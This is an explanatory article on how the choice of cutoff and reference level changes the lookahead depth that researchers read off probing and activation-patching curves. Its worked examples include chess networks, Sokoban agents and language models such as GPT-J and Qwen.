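# How the choice of threshold sets the lookahead depth read off probing and patching curves

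## From a falling curve to a single depth

Lookahead depth is meant to measure how many steps ahead a neural network's internal computation reaches while producing a single output. A chess network outputs one move, and a language model outputs one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. While computing that output, either network may already hold information about later moves or tokens. Researchers in interpretability (the study of what goes on inside neural networks) look for this information in the activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

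Many papers report a single figure of this kind. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, concludes that a chess network can process board states "up to seven moves ahead". *ParaScopes* (2025) reports that its methods can decode the equivalent of "5+ tokens" of future text from small language models. Papers also use such figures to rank networks. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) compares two networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A classifier trained on the smaller network's activations could predict box moves fewer steps in advance, and the paper takes this as a sign that the smaller network is less capable of planning.

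Depth in moves is easy to confuse with depth in layers, but a network with many layers can have a small lookahead depth. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) uses "deeper" for layers that come later in the network, though it also mentions the planning depth of human players, which is measured in moves.

### Reading activations and overwriting them

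*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) provides the standard chess example, using the network in the engine Leela Chess Zero. The network receives one board and gives a probability for every legal move, with no search program attached. In one puzzle, White can win only by putting a knight on g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then mates by moving a rook to h4. The network finds the knight move, perhaps because its activations already represent the rook move, or perhaps because knight sacrifices tend to work in similar positions. The output would be the same either way, so it can't show which explanation is right. Jenner's blog post about the project lists a further question from its early days: "How deep and wide is the search tree?"

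One method is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information out of a network's activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method and its weaknesses. For the puzzle above, the researcher runs the network on thousands of positions, saves the activations, and labels each set with the square where the later rook (or other piece) will land. The researcher then trains the classifier on most of the positions and tests it on the rest. If it predicts the right square far more often than chance, the activations contain information about that move.

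The classifier has to be small because a large one might learn to compute the chess itself. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, probed a Sokoban agent with classifiers of as few as 160 parameters. As a baseline, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw picture of the board instead of the agent's activations, and it did far worse.

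Activation patching interferes with the network instead. The researcher replaces one internal activation with the value it had on another input and measures how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure:

1. Choose two similar inputs that differ in one key respect.
2. Run the network on one of them and save its activations.
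3. Run it on the other, but overwrite a chosen activation with the saved value.
4. Compare the output with what the network gives when nobody interferes, then repeat for other activations.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from outside chess, in which a language model completes "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome". Copying in an internal state from a matching sentence about the Eiffel Tower changes the answer to "Paris". In the chess puzzle, the two inputs are boards that differ by a single piece. If overwriting the activation at h4, the rook's future square, sharply lowers the probability of the knight move, information stored there mattered for the present choice.

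The direction of copying matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying an activation from the altered input into the original one tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered one tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. If the output needs two components together, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. The same network and pair of inputs can therefore show a strong patching effect in one direction and none in the other.

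*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used both probing and patching on rhyming couplets. Given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model should write a second line ending in something like "night". The rhyme word comes on average eight tokens after the line break. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme word from the activations at the line break, and the probes did well on the largest models of three families. Then they replaced the activation at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched 63% of completions to the new rhyme in Gemma-3-27B at the best layer, but almost none in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

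So a probe can find information in activations where that information has no effect. Probing measures what a network encodes and patching measures what it uses, so a depth from one can't replace a depth from the other. The same mismatch appears in chess. Cruz found with probes that the network holds information about the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when these differed from the squares of the player's own moves. He does not conclude that the replies are irrelevant, since patching one square at a time can miss an effect that many components share.

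### What counts as one step

The horizon h is how far ahead the predicted or disturbed item lies. It is measured in moves, tokens or environment steps (single actions in a game such as Sokoban), depending on the network. Here, h = 1 is the item the network is about to output and h = 2 is the one after it, so a depth of 1 means no lookahead beyond the current output.

Chess players often use "move" for a turn by each side, but Jenner and colleagues and Cruz use it for one turn by one side, called a half-move or ply. Chess problems count only the winning side's moves, so "mate in four" takes seven half-moves. Jenner and colleagues describe the third half-move as two turns ahead because they don't count the present one. Cruz counts the present half-move as the first, so "seven moves ahead" means the seventh half-move, which Jenner and colleagues would call six turns ahead.

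Papers that measure lookahead in tokens start counting from different numbers. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) starts from 0, so when a model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City", "New" is N = 0 and "York" is N = 1. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) and *LightMTP* (2026) count the next token as 1. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) numbers the generated tokens from 1 but the internal states that determine them from 0.

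| Work | Label in the work | What it refers to | Horizon h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues | 2 turns ahead | third half-move | 3 |
| Cruz | seven moves ahead | seventh half-move | 7 |
| Pal and colleagues | N = 1 | second token to come | 2 |
| Xu and colleagues | offset 1 | next token | 1 |
| *LightMTP* | k = 2 | second token to come | 2 |
| Ustaomeroglu and colleagues | state at τ = 1 | second token to come | 2 |

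An error of one sounds harmless, but many of the depths under dispute are below five.

The amount of text a token covers also varies. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for the word "Colosseum", as Lincroft and colleagues point out, and each model splits text differently. A depth of four tokens might cover a short phrase in one place and reach no further than the end of a single name in another. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) had models write out lists of numbers and examined offsets of up to 172 tokens. The same range covers only 58 numbers, because commas and spaces take up tokens too.

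Some probes have no fixed horizon. Bush and colleagues probed for the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square of the Sokoban board, whether that happened two steps later or twenty. Success at this is good evidence that the agent represents its future path, but to get a depth from it, one would have to sort the squares by how many steps the agent takes to reach them.

### The rule that makes a curve into a number

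Scoring the probe or patch separately at each horizon h gives a decay curve, s(h), which usually falls as h grows. Ma and Rui plotted such curves for ordinary text as a comparison for their couplets. Accuracy dropped with each added token of distance until, at eight tokens ahead, the probes were no better than a model that uses only token frequencies. The accuracy of Cruz's chess probes also falls over seven half-moves, and at the seventh it is "considerably low, but still non-negligible".

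Nothing in a smooth decline marks the place where lookahead stops. The researcher has to supply it, in the form of a cutoff c, the score that a horizon must reach in order to count:

depth = the largest h for which s(h) ≥ c

Under the last-success rule, the depth is the furthest horizon whose score reaches the cutoff c, even if a shorter horizon fails. The first-failure rule is stricter because it requires every score from s(1) to s(depth) to reach c, so the depth is the last horizon before the first failure. The two rules give the same depth when the curve only falls.

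Real curves don't always fall. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small language models to write out a path through a network of points. On the shorter paths, the activations from before the first output carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. They suspect that the model works backwards from the goal. Patching curves in chess have gaps. In most of his groups of five-move puzzles, Cruz found a noticeable effect at the square of the fifth half-move, but no significant direct effect at the squares of the second or fourth when those moves had squares of their own. Taken at face value, these results give a depth of 5 under the last-success rule and 1 under the first-failure rule. The larger number seems closer to the truth here, because it is hard to see how a network could use its own fifth half-move while ignoring the replies in between. The gap may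 well come from limits on what patching can detect. This argument depends on knowledge of chess, though, and can't be made from the curve alone.

The rule also depends on other choices, beginning with the score. Ma and Rui's curves for ordinary text count a success whenever the right token is among the probe's top five guesses, and requiring it to be the top guess could only lower them. Bush and colleagues use a score that averages over the possible answers, because the agent never visits most squares and a probe that always answered "never" would otherwise look good. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measure shared information and divide by the highest value in the same experiment, so 0.5 means half of the peak. They warn against reading their values as absolute amounts. A cutoff of 0.5 would therefore mean something different in each study.

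A score also needs a reference level, which is the score to expect if the network held no information about the future item. This level can come from blind guessing, guessing from token frequencies, a probe on the raw board, or a probe on an untrained copy of the network. Pal and colleagues compared their results with a table of which token tends to follow which. That table alone predicted the second token to come correctly 20.1% of the time. The cutoff can be set at the reference level, some distance above it, or at an unrelated round number.

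Finally, a researcher can average the scores over all test positions and apply the cutoff to the resulting curve, or can find a depth for each position, or each narrow type of position, and then average the depths. Cruz sorted his puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in one group and hardly any in another, so a curve averaged over both groups would not have described either one.

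### An invented example

An imaginary chess network can show how much the cutoff alone affects the lookahead depth read off a curve. A probe predicts the target square, one of 64, of the half-move at horizon h. The figures below are invented.

| Horizon h | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, trained network | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
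| Same probe, untrained network | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The trained network's curve falls at every step, so the last-success and first-failure rules give the same depth at any threshold. Suppose one researcher wants a reliable probe and requires an accuracy of at least 90%. Only h = 1 passes, so the researcher reports that the depth is 1 and that the network represents nothing beyond the move it is about to play.

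A second researcher wants to know whether the activations hold any information at all, so she requires only that the probe beat a random guess among 64 squares, which is right 1/64 of the time, or about 0.016. The trained network's lowest score, 0.14 at h = 8, is about nine times this cutoff. Every horizon passes, and since the table stops at 8, the depth by this cutoff is at least 8.

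## Above chance, and which chance

The second researcher's rule is an above-chance cutoff, with chance taken to mean a blind guess. A rule of this kind sets the cutoff at a reference level r. Matching the reference level shows nothing, so the score has to exceed it:

depth = the largest h for which s(h) > r(h)

Researchers have at least six ways to get r(h), so the rule still requires a choice even though it contains no round number like 90%.

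| Reference level | Explanation that a higher score rules out |
|---|---|
| Guessing evenly among all answers | The probe has learned nothing |
| Giving the commonest answer, or guessing by frequency | The probe has only learned which answers are common |
| Guessing from the current item, as with word pairs | The probe has only learned what usually follows what |
| The same probe on an untrained network | The probe and the network's wiring do all the work |
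| The same probe on the raw input | The answer is just as easy to read off the input |
| The same probe on random labels | The probe could learn any labels equally well by rote |

### Guessing without a network

A probe can beat uniform guessing by learning which answers are common, even if the activations contain no useful information. Bush and colleagues' Sokoban probes choose between four directions and "never" for each square, so uniform guessing would be right 20% of the time. One comparison probe received only the square's contents, such as a wall or a box, as input. It answered "never" almost every time, and 82.8% of those answers were right, but it did not correctly identify any square labelled up, down or left. Its accuracy would therefore overstate how well it could predict the agent's future.

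For text, Ma and Rui's baseline guesses from token frequencies, which accounts for the advantage of guessing common tokens. Pal and colleagues' bigram baseline uses a table of which token follows which, so it also accounts for what can be predicted from the current token alone.

Chess has something like word pairs too. In 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected, up from 47% before the selection, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. Guessing the first move's square therefore predicts the square of the second half-move with 83% accuracy, without looking at the board. On puzzles like these, the invented network's 0.72 at h = 2 would be far above a random guess but still below that 83%.

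### The same probe on an untrained network

A chance level based on the number of possible answers does not account for how much chess a probe can learn for itself. To measure this, researchers run the same positions through a copy of the network with random weights and train a new probe on its activations. The copy has the same architecture but has learned nothing about chess.

Jenner and colleagues made this comparison for the third half-move (h = 3). Their probe starts from the square where the first move lands, which they can take from the network's output. It then combines the activations at that square with those at each of the 64 squares to predict where the third half-move will land. They trained a probe for each layer on 70% of about 22,500 puzzles and tested it on the rest. Accuracy peaked at 92 ± 1% after layer 12 of 15. On the randomly initialised copy it was only 15 ± 2%. (The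 margins are two standard errors, and they include the variation between five training runs.)

The probe on the untrained copy thus scores nearly ten times the 1/64 expected from guessing. Random weights probably preserve information about the board in scrambled form, so the probe can still learn, for instance, that the third half-move often lands near the first or on an enemy piece. The choice of reference level hardly matters for a probe that scores 92%, but it would determine whether a score of 10% counts as above chance, because 10% is about six times the guessing rate and still below the score for the untrained copy.

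The 92% also applies only to forced sequences. Jenner and colleagues dropped every puzzle in which a small chess network gave the opponent's actual reply a probability below 50%, because no probe could predict the third half-move well if it depended on a free choice by the opponent. Accuracy would presumably be lower in ordinary positions.

An untrained network can also set the reference level too high. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read each word's part of speech from the activations of the language model ELMo. A linear probe reached 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's own representations of single words. The second layer probably holds more information about parts of speech than this 0.3-point gap suggests. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the untrained network passes on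 each word's identity in an easily readable form, and a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech. Word identity was harder to read from the trained layer, so the probe there must have relied on something that ELMo had learned.

An untrained chess network may likewise preserve the layout of the board better than a trained one. In the invented table, the trained network scores 0.14 at h = 8 and the untrained one 0.15. The trained network may score lower because it keeps less of the raw board in a form that a small probe can use, so the gap doesn't show that training removed information about the eighth half-move.

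### The same probe on the raw input

Bush and colleagues used the raw observation as their baseline for both games they studied. An untrained agent would have been an awkward baseline in Sokoban, because the labels depend on what the agent goes on to do. An agent with random weights moves differently, so its labels change along with its activations. For this reason, Bush and colleagues had to collect new data from each training checkpoint they probed. A probe on the raw board can keep the trained agent's labels.

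They scored their probes with F1, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given label and is usually right when it gives that label. Averaged over the five labels, the single-square probe for the agent's own movements scored 0.85 on the agent's last layer and 0.23 on the raw board. With a three-by-three block of squares as input, the score rose only to 0.90 on the agent's activations but doubled to 0.46 on the raw board.

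So this reference level depends on how much of the board the probe takes as input. The single-square comparison is biased in the agent's favour because the agent's activation at a square already contains information from elsewhere on the board, whereas the square's raw contents hold no information about neighbouring squares.

Bush and colleagues also trained probes that could use the whole board to predict the agent's action 1 to 10 steps ahead, a task much closer to measuring lookahead depth. The probes on the agent's activations beat those on the raw observation only slightly, and Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent does not represent its future actions in this form, or at least not in a way that a linear probe can read. Under the above-chance rule, however, the same curves give a depth of at least 10 if the small lead holds at all ten distances.

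Bush and colleagues' second game was Mini PacMan, in which the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it. Probes trained, as in Sokoban, to predict where the agent would step at any later point found little. When the target was limited to the next 16 steps, probes could decode which squares the agent would visit, though Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary. The 16 steps are the length of the prediction window, not a lookahead depth, since a probe could do fairly well by predicting the first few steps and missing the rest.

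### Random labels

A probe may also do well because it has memorised the answers. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that maps "walk" to "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang proposed the control task to measure how well a probe can do this. They give each word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 parts of speech and keep that label for every occurrence of the word. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe trained on them has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

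They did the same for a second task, in which the probe has to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. These are their results for ELMo's first layer, in percentage points:

| Task | Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Grammatical dependence | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
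| Grammatical dependence | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The two probes for part of speech are almost equally accurate, but the one with a hidden layer can also learn nearly any labels it is given, so its 97.3% accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. The method remains in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it as a baseline for probe accuracy.

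The control score would make a strange cutoff, though. In the last row it is higher than the real score, so anyone using an above-control rule would conclude that ELMo's first layer holds no information about grammatical dependence. With the less accurate bilinear probe, they would conclude that it holds some. The control score comes from a different task, and 93.0% on random labels is not what the probe would score on the real labels if the activations held no information about them.

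*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) also questions what the control score measures, pointing out that a lookup table can solve a control task with no learned parameters. The table returns the label that a word had in the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. Its error rate is the share of test words that are new multiplied by how often the most common label is wrong. If 5% of the test words were new and the most common label were wrong 85% of the time, the table would score about 96%.

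The control score also varies with the activations, even when the type of probe stays the same. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially on a random model. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe instead had a higher control score on the untrained network. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives 75.7% there and 65.2% on ELMo's second layer.

Control tasks are harder to construct for chess because positions rarely repeat as words do. A researcher could pair each square of the first move with a fixed random square and train the probe to predict the partner. But a probe like that of Jenner and colleagues, which is given the first square, might memorise most of the 64 pairs. Accuracy on the real task would then exceed the control score at almost no horizon, however much the network had computed. Selectivity seems more useful for choosing between probes than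 for deciding where a decay curve ends.

### A separate level for each horizon

In the invented table, the untrained network scores 0.15 at every horizon. The trained network beats this at h = 7, with 0.18, but not at h = 8, with 0.14, so the depth is 7. With blind guessing as the reference level, the depth was at least 8. That was only a lower bound, because the table stops at h = 8, whereas 7 is an end point within the data. If the reference level were instead a raw-board probe scoring 0.25 at every horizon, the depth would be 5.

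Cruz's figure of seven half-moves depends partly on a comparison of this sort. His main probing result comes from a set of puzzles that he labels 1123456. Each digit stands for the square where a half-move lands, so the first two half-moves share a square and the other five have squares of their own. An appendix describes the probe's accuracy at the seventh half-move, "non-negligible" in the main text, as "only slightly better" than for a random network. Both can be true, and for the above-chance rule a slight lead is enough. But a reader who sees "up to seven moves ahead" may imagine a network with a fairly good idea of its seventh half-move, and the probe gives little support for that. (Cruz's argument also draws on a small patching effect at the same square.)

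These puzzles end at the seventh half-move, so the rule gives a depth of at least 7. Cruz thinks the seventh is near the limit of the network's lookahead. That is plausible given how low the accuracy has fallen, but the puzzles have no eighth half-move on which to test it.

The random network's accuracy varies with the horizon. In a set labelled 12345, where all five half-moves land on different squares, Cruz found that its accuracy was notably higher for the first two half-moves than for the other three. He suggests that this may reflect biases or common patterns in chess openings. The current board may also contain more information about imminent moves. Either way, a single reference level for the whole curve would be wrong.

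Suppose the untrained network in the invented table had instead scored 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.13, 0.12, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.10. The easy early horizons raise the average to about 0.16. A researcher who used that average as the cutoff would report a depth of 7, because the trained network scores only 0.14 at h = 8. Comparing each horizon with its own reference level gives a depth of at least 8, because 0.14 is above the untrained network's score of 0.10 at that horizon.

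Separate levels also help in interpreting curves that do not fall steadily. In the 12345 set, the probe on the trained network predicted the fourth half-move (the opponent's) less accurately than the fifth (the player's). Cruz suggests that the network may represent the opponent's moves less directly. If the random network showed the same dip, a simpler explanation would be that the fourth square is harder to guess.

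### Whether everything above the level is lookahead

The case for the above-chance rule is that it keeps weak evidence that a higher cutoff would discard. A chess network is trained to choose a good move in the present position, not to report later ones. If a later move is nevertheless easier to predict from its activations than from those of an untrained copy, training must have added information that bears on that move, even if the signal is faint, as it may be for the seventh half-move.

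The future may be predictable from the present input alone. In a forced chess puzzle, for example, the board and the rules determine the whole solution. Hewitt and Liang point out that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from it. The raw board, the untrained network and the trained network may therefore all contain the answer, and differ only in how easily a small probe can extract it. A score above the reference level shows that training made the later move easier to extract, but it doesn't show why.

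One possible reason is lookahead. Another is that the network computes facts about the present position that correlate with certain later moves. In the puzzle where the rook mates on h4, a network might mark weakly defended squares near the enemy king, including h4. A probe could learn to choose such squares even if the network never represented the sacrifice, the capture and the mate as a sequence. An untrained network would not mark those squares, and a small probe could not work them out from the raw board, so beating either reference level would not exclude this explanation.

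Jenner and colleagues partly excluded it by discarding any puzzle in which the small chess network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves, so cues that this network could exploit are unlikely to give the solution away. A researcher could also use the small network to set a stricter reference level, by probing it for the later moves. Information that a modest chess player could extract from the present board would then count towards r(h). The comparison would be imperfect, since the small network has a different design and about 390,000 parameters, while the large one has 109 million.

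The objection matters more when the lead is small. To explain 92% accuracy at the third half-move, the right square would have to be predictable from facts about the present in nine of ten difficult puzzles, and it is not clear how knowing such facts would differ from having found the move. But a weak tendency for late moves to land near the enemy king might be enough to explain a slight lead at the seventh half-move. The above-chance rule sets the depth at the furthest horizon that passes, and on a falling curve that is usually where the lead is smallest and the case for lookahead weakest.

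Lookahead can also be present when the lead is small. Bush and colleagues argue that their Sokoban agent does plan, but stores the plan as a direction for each square. On their account, the probes for future actions pick up a little of this plan but cannot identify which of several planned paths the agent will follow. The small lead over the raw board probably comes from lookahead in this case, but accuracy at each number of steps is a poor guide to how far the plan extends.

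## Fixed levels of accuracy

A researcher who wants stronger evidence than accuracy slightly above chance can set a fixed threshold, such as 50% or 90%. A fixed threshold is easy to state and doesn't require comparison with an untrained network. But nothing about a network makes 50% a better choice than 45%, and on some curves choosing one over the other changes the measured lookahead depth.

### Absolute and relative levels

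An absolute cutoff is the same score in every study. A relative cutoff is a share q of some quantity that varies between studies. If s(1) is the score at horizon 1 and r is the reference level, the cutoff c could be:

- a share of the score at horizon 1: c = q × s(1)
- a share of the distance from the reference level to a perfect score: c = r + q × (1 − r)
- a share of the lead at horizon 1: c = r + q × (s(1) − r)

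In the invented table, the trained network's scores fall from 0.90 at horizon 1 to 0.14 at horizon 8. With the untrained network's 0.15 as the reference level, the depths are:

| Cutoff | Score required | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.90 | 1 |
| Half the distance from the reference level to perfect | 0.575 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 3 |
| Half the score at horizon 1 | 0.45 | 3 |
| A tenth of the lead at horizon 1 | 0.225 | 5 |

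The last row nearly gives 6, since the score at h = 6 is 0.22 and misses the cutoff by half a percentage point.

Fixed levels make most sense when somebody wants to use the probe. A person who relies on it for warnings of a network's later moves needs to know how often it is right, such as "at least 90% of the time up to this horizon". Fixed levels are less suitable for comparing studies, because the guessing rate differs between tasks. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, but it is 32 times the guessing rate for a choice among 64 squares.

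Measuring from the reference level to a perfect score corrects for this. Halfway is 75% for the yes-or-no question and about 51% for the 64 squares. But the correction assumes that a perfect score is possible, and often it isn't. A language model's tokens are usually drawn at random from a probability distribution, so even knowing the distribution exactly would not reveal which token comes fourth. In chess, later moves depend on the opponent's choices. If the best possible score falls as the horizon grows, a fixed cutoff becomes harder to reach further ahead, even if the network encodes all the available information.

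Setting the threshold as a share of the network's own score at horizon 1 can give a greater depth to a network that is less accurate at most horizons. Suppose a second invented network scores 0.30 at all eight horizons. Half of its score at horizon 1 is 0.15, so every horizon passes and its depth is at least 8. The original network gets a depth of 3 by the same rule, although it is more accurate at each of the first five horizons. This kind of threshold measures how slowly the score falls, regardless of how high it starts.

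### How far the depth moves with the cutoff

To see how much the choice of level matters, treat the horizon as continuous by drawing a line through the points of the decay curve. The depth d is then the place where the curve crosses the cutoff, so s(d) = c. If the cutoff changes by a small amount Δc, the crossing moves by some distance Δd. Close to d the curve is nearly straight, with slope s′(d), so the new crossing satisfies

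s(d) + s′(d) × Δd ≈ c + Δc

and, because s(d) = c,

Δd ≈ Δc / s′(d)

On a falling curve, a lower cutoff gives a greater depth. A small change in the cutoff hardly changes the depth where the curve is steep, but can change it a lot where the curve is nearly flat. In the invented table, the score drops by 0.14 between h = 3 and h = 4, so lowering the cutoff by 0.07 there adds 0.5 to the crossing point. Between h = 6 and h = 7 the score drops by only 0.04, and at that slope the same change would add 1.75.

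Researchers report depths as whole numbers, so as the cutoff changes, the depth stays the same over a range of cutoffs and then jumps. On a falling curve, the depth equals d for every cutoff above s(d + 1) and up to s(d). Any cutoff above 0.42 and up to 0.56 gives the invented network a depth of 3, a range of 14 percentage points. The range for a depth of 6 is only 4 points wide. Researchers could report this range beside the depth with no extra work, which would show readers how much the depth depends on the cutoff.

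The same formula covers changes in the scores. Raising every score by five points, for example by testing on easier positions, has the same effect as lowering the cutoff by five points.

Exponential decay is a useful special case. Here the lead over the reference level shrinks by the same proportion with every step:

s(h) − r = A × e^(−h/τ)

A sets the size of the lead, and τ is the number of steps over which it falls to 1/e, or about 37%, of its earlier value. If the cutoff demands a lead of k, the crossing is at

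d = τ × ln(A/k)

Halving the required lead gives a depth of τ × ln(2A/k), which is d + τ ln 2. The increase is about 0.69τ, whatever the lead was before. With τ = 4, going from a lead of 40 points to 20 adds 2.8 steps, and so does going from 2 points to 1. As the cutoff gets more lenient, the depth on such a curve keeps growing until the lead is too small to measure.

### A cliff in a counting task

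On some curves the problem hardly arises. Xu and colleagues studied language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In one task, Parity, the model decides whether a given digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list, and it counts through the list in writing. After each digit, a probe called Tele-Lens predicts the final answer from the activations by passing them through a small trained adapter and then the model's own output layer.

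They tested Qwen3-32B as released and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had trained further on their tasks by reinforcement learning. For the smaller model, the probe scored 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 with three, two and one digits left to count, then 0.97 after the last digit. For Qwen3-32B, the score rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point.

The depth is 1 in both models for any cutoff between 0.52 and 0.94, if each counted digit is one step and the answer comes directly after the last counted digit. Only a cutoff of exactly 0.50 is a problem, because that is the guessing rate here. It gives the smaller model a depth of 3, since two scores of 0.51 narrowly pass.

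Part of the cliff comes from the parity task, in which a count that leaves out even one digit is a poor guide to the answer. In one list that Xu and colleagues print, 18 of the 41 digits are the one to be counted, so with one digit left, the running count would have the right parity only about 56% of the time. With more digits left, a network that looked ahead over all but one of them would still score close to chance, so partial lookahead would not show up in the curve. The depth of 1 still holds, however. When one digit remained, the probe did not detect the answer, even though that digit was in the prompt and looking one step further would have been enough.

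A second task, Cycle, is to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of arrows. In the example Xu and colleagues plot, the score again stays flat and then jumps, this time when the written reasoning completes a path or cycle.

### A slope in the written reasoning

The same probe produces a different kind of curve when it predicts the next tokens of the reasoning instead of the answer. Xu and colleagues gave the adapter a target offset, from the next token to the eighth, and counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among its top five. They chose this lenient score because the model samples its text. On the smaller model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and declined from there, most clearly on tasks about knowledge and meaning. It stayed high at larger offsets only on tasks such as Parity and Cycle, whose written solutions follow a regular pattern.

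At a 50% threshold, the general depth is 2. Xu and colleagues call these models' planning "myopic", and the sharp drop in accuracy supports this well for answers that depend on exact step-by-step work. For tokens, the depth of 2 depends much more on the threshold and the scoring. It might have been smaller if they had counted only the top guess, and it could have been 8 or more if they had required only some improvement over guessing by token frequency.

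In the structured tasks, the measured lookahead depth also depends heavily on what the probe has to predict. On Parity, the smaller model's activations contain a fair amount of information about tokens several places ahead, but none about the answer one digit before the end. The written count repeats one format, so a probe can predict much of it without information about whether the total will be even. A long token depth on such text is therefore weak evidence of planning.

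Qwen3-32B had much lower token accuracy than the smaller model on every task, so the same 50% level would presumably give it a smaller depth, at least on the structured tasks. This wouldn't show that the larger model has a shorter lookahead, because more regular text is easier to predict at any distance, and the smaller model had learned a more decisive style on these tasks. The smaller model's reasoning averages roughly 1,000 characters per problem, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B.

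In one experiment, Xu and colleagues had a practical reason to choose a threshold, because they wanted the model to skip written reasoning on easy questions. They measured the probe's uncertainty about the answer over the first five tokens, on a scale from 0 (no uncertainty) to 1 (maximum uncertainty), and had the model answer immediately if the uncertainty fell below the threshold. For Qwen3-32B, a threshold of 0.1 skipped the reasoning on 16.2% of the questions in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and a threshold of 0.2 skipped it on 28.8%. Neither threshold skipped the reasoning on any Parity question. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 increased the average loss of accuracy across all tasks from 0.03 to 0.37 percentage points. Researchers can justify choosing one threshold over the other by weighing the computing time saved against the mistakes added. A lookahead depth usually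 has no such practical use, so its threshold can't be justified this way.

### A near-plateau in GPT-J

In a 2023 study by Pal and colleagues, the lookahead depth read off the curve depends almost entirely on the chosen level of accuracy. They measured how well upcoming tokens can be predicted from a single internal state of the language model GPT-J-6B. Their most successful method resembles activation patching. They copy the state at the last token of a text such as "Madison Square Garden is located in" into an unrelated prompt and check whether the model continues with "New York City".

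In the best version, the unrelated prompt consists of ten artificial tokens instead of ordinary language. Pal and colleagues trained these tokens to extract as much information from the saved state as possible.

For tokens after the next one, the method matched the model's own continuation just over 48% of the time at best. For the fourth token ahead, the furthest tested, it matched 46.9% of the time. With a cutoff of 50%, no token beyond the next one passes, so the depth is at most 1 and there is no lookahead. With a cutoff of 45%, the fourth token passes, so the depth by the last-success rule is at least 4. Both cutoffs are round numbers that a careful researcher might have picked in advance.

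Pal and colleagues drew their 1,000 test tokens from positions where GPT-J had predicted the following token correctly. These positions are probably easier than average, which would raise the whole curve. Because the curve is shallow, a rise of a few points could account for the entire gap between a depth of 1 and a depth of 4.

The flatness may come partly from the method. When Pal and colleagues test the fourth token, they first add the true first, second and third tokens to the prompt. With "New York" already in the prompt, the model needs little help from a transplanted state to produce "City". The fourth-token score therefore reflects both the transplanted state and the three visible tokens, and the visible tokens' share grows with the horizon. A fair baseline would use the same prompt and the same true tokens without the transplanted state. Their word-pair table does not account for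 the help from these tokens. So even with the 45% cutoff, the scores may not show that one state of GPT-J reaches four tokens ahead.

### Task length at 50% and 80%

The "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes for each system it tests depends on a chosen level in the same way. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the system is expected to succeed with a stated probability. This well-known measurement from outside interpretability describes the difficulty of tasks, not how far a network looks ahead internally. It also differs from the time the system spends working, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

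METR first estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, on its original set of tasks. According to the statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, it was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives both figures in the text but uses the 50% figure in its headline.

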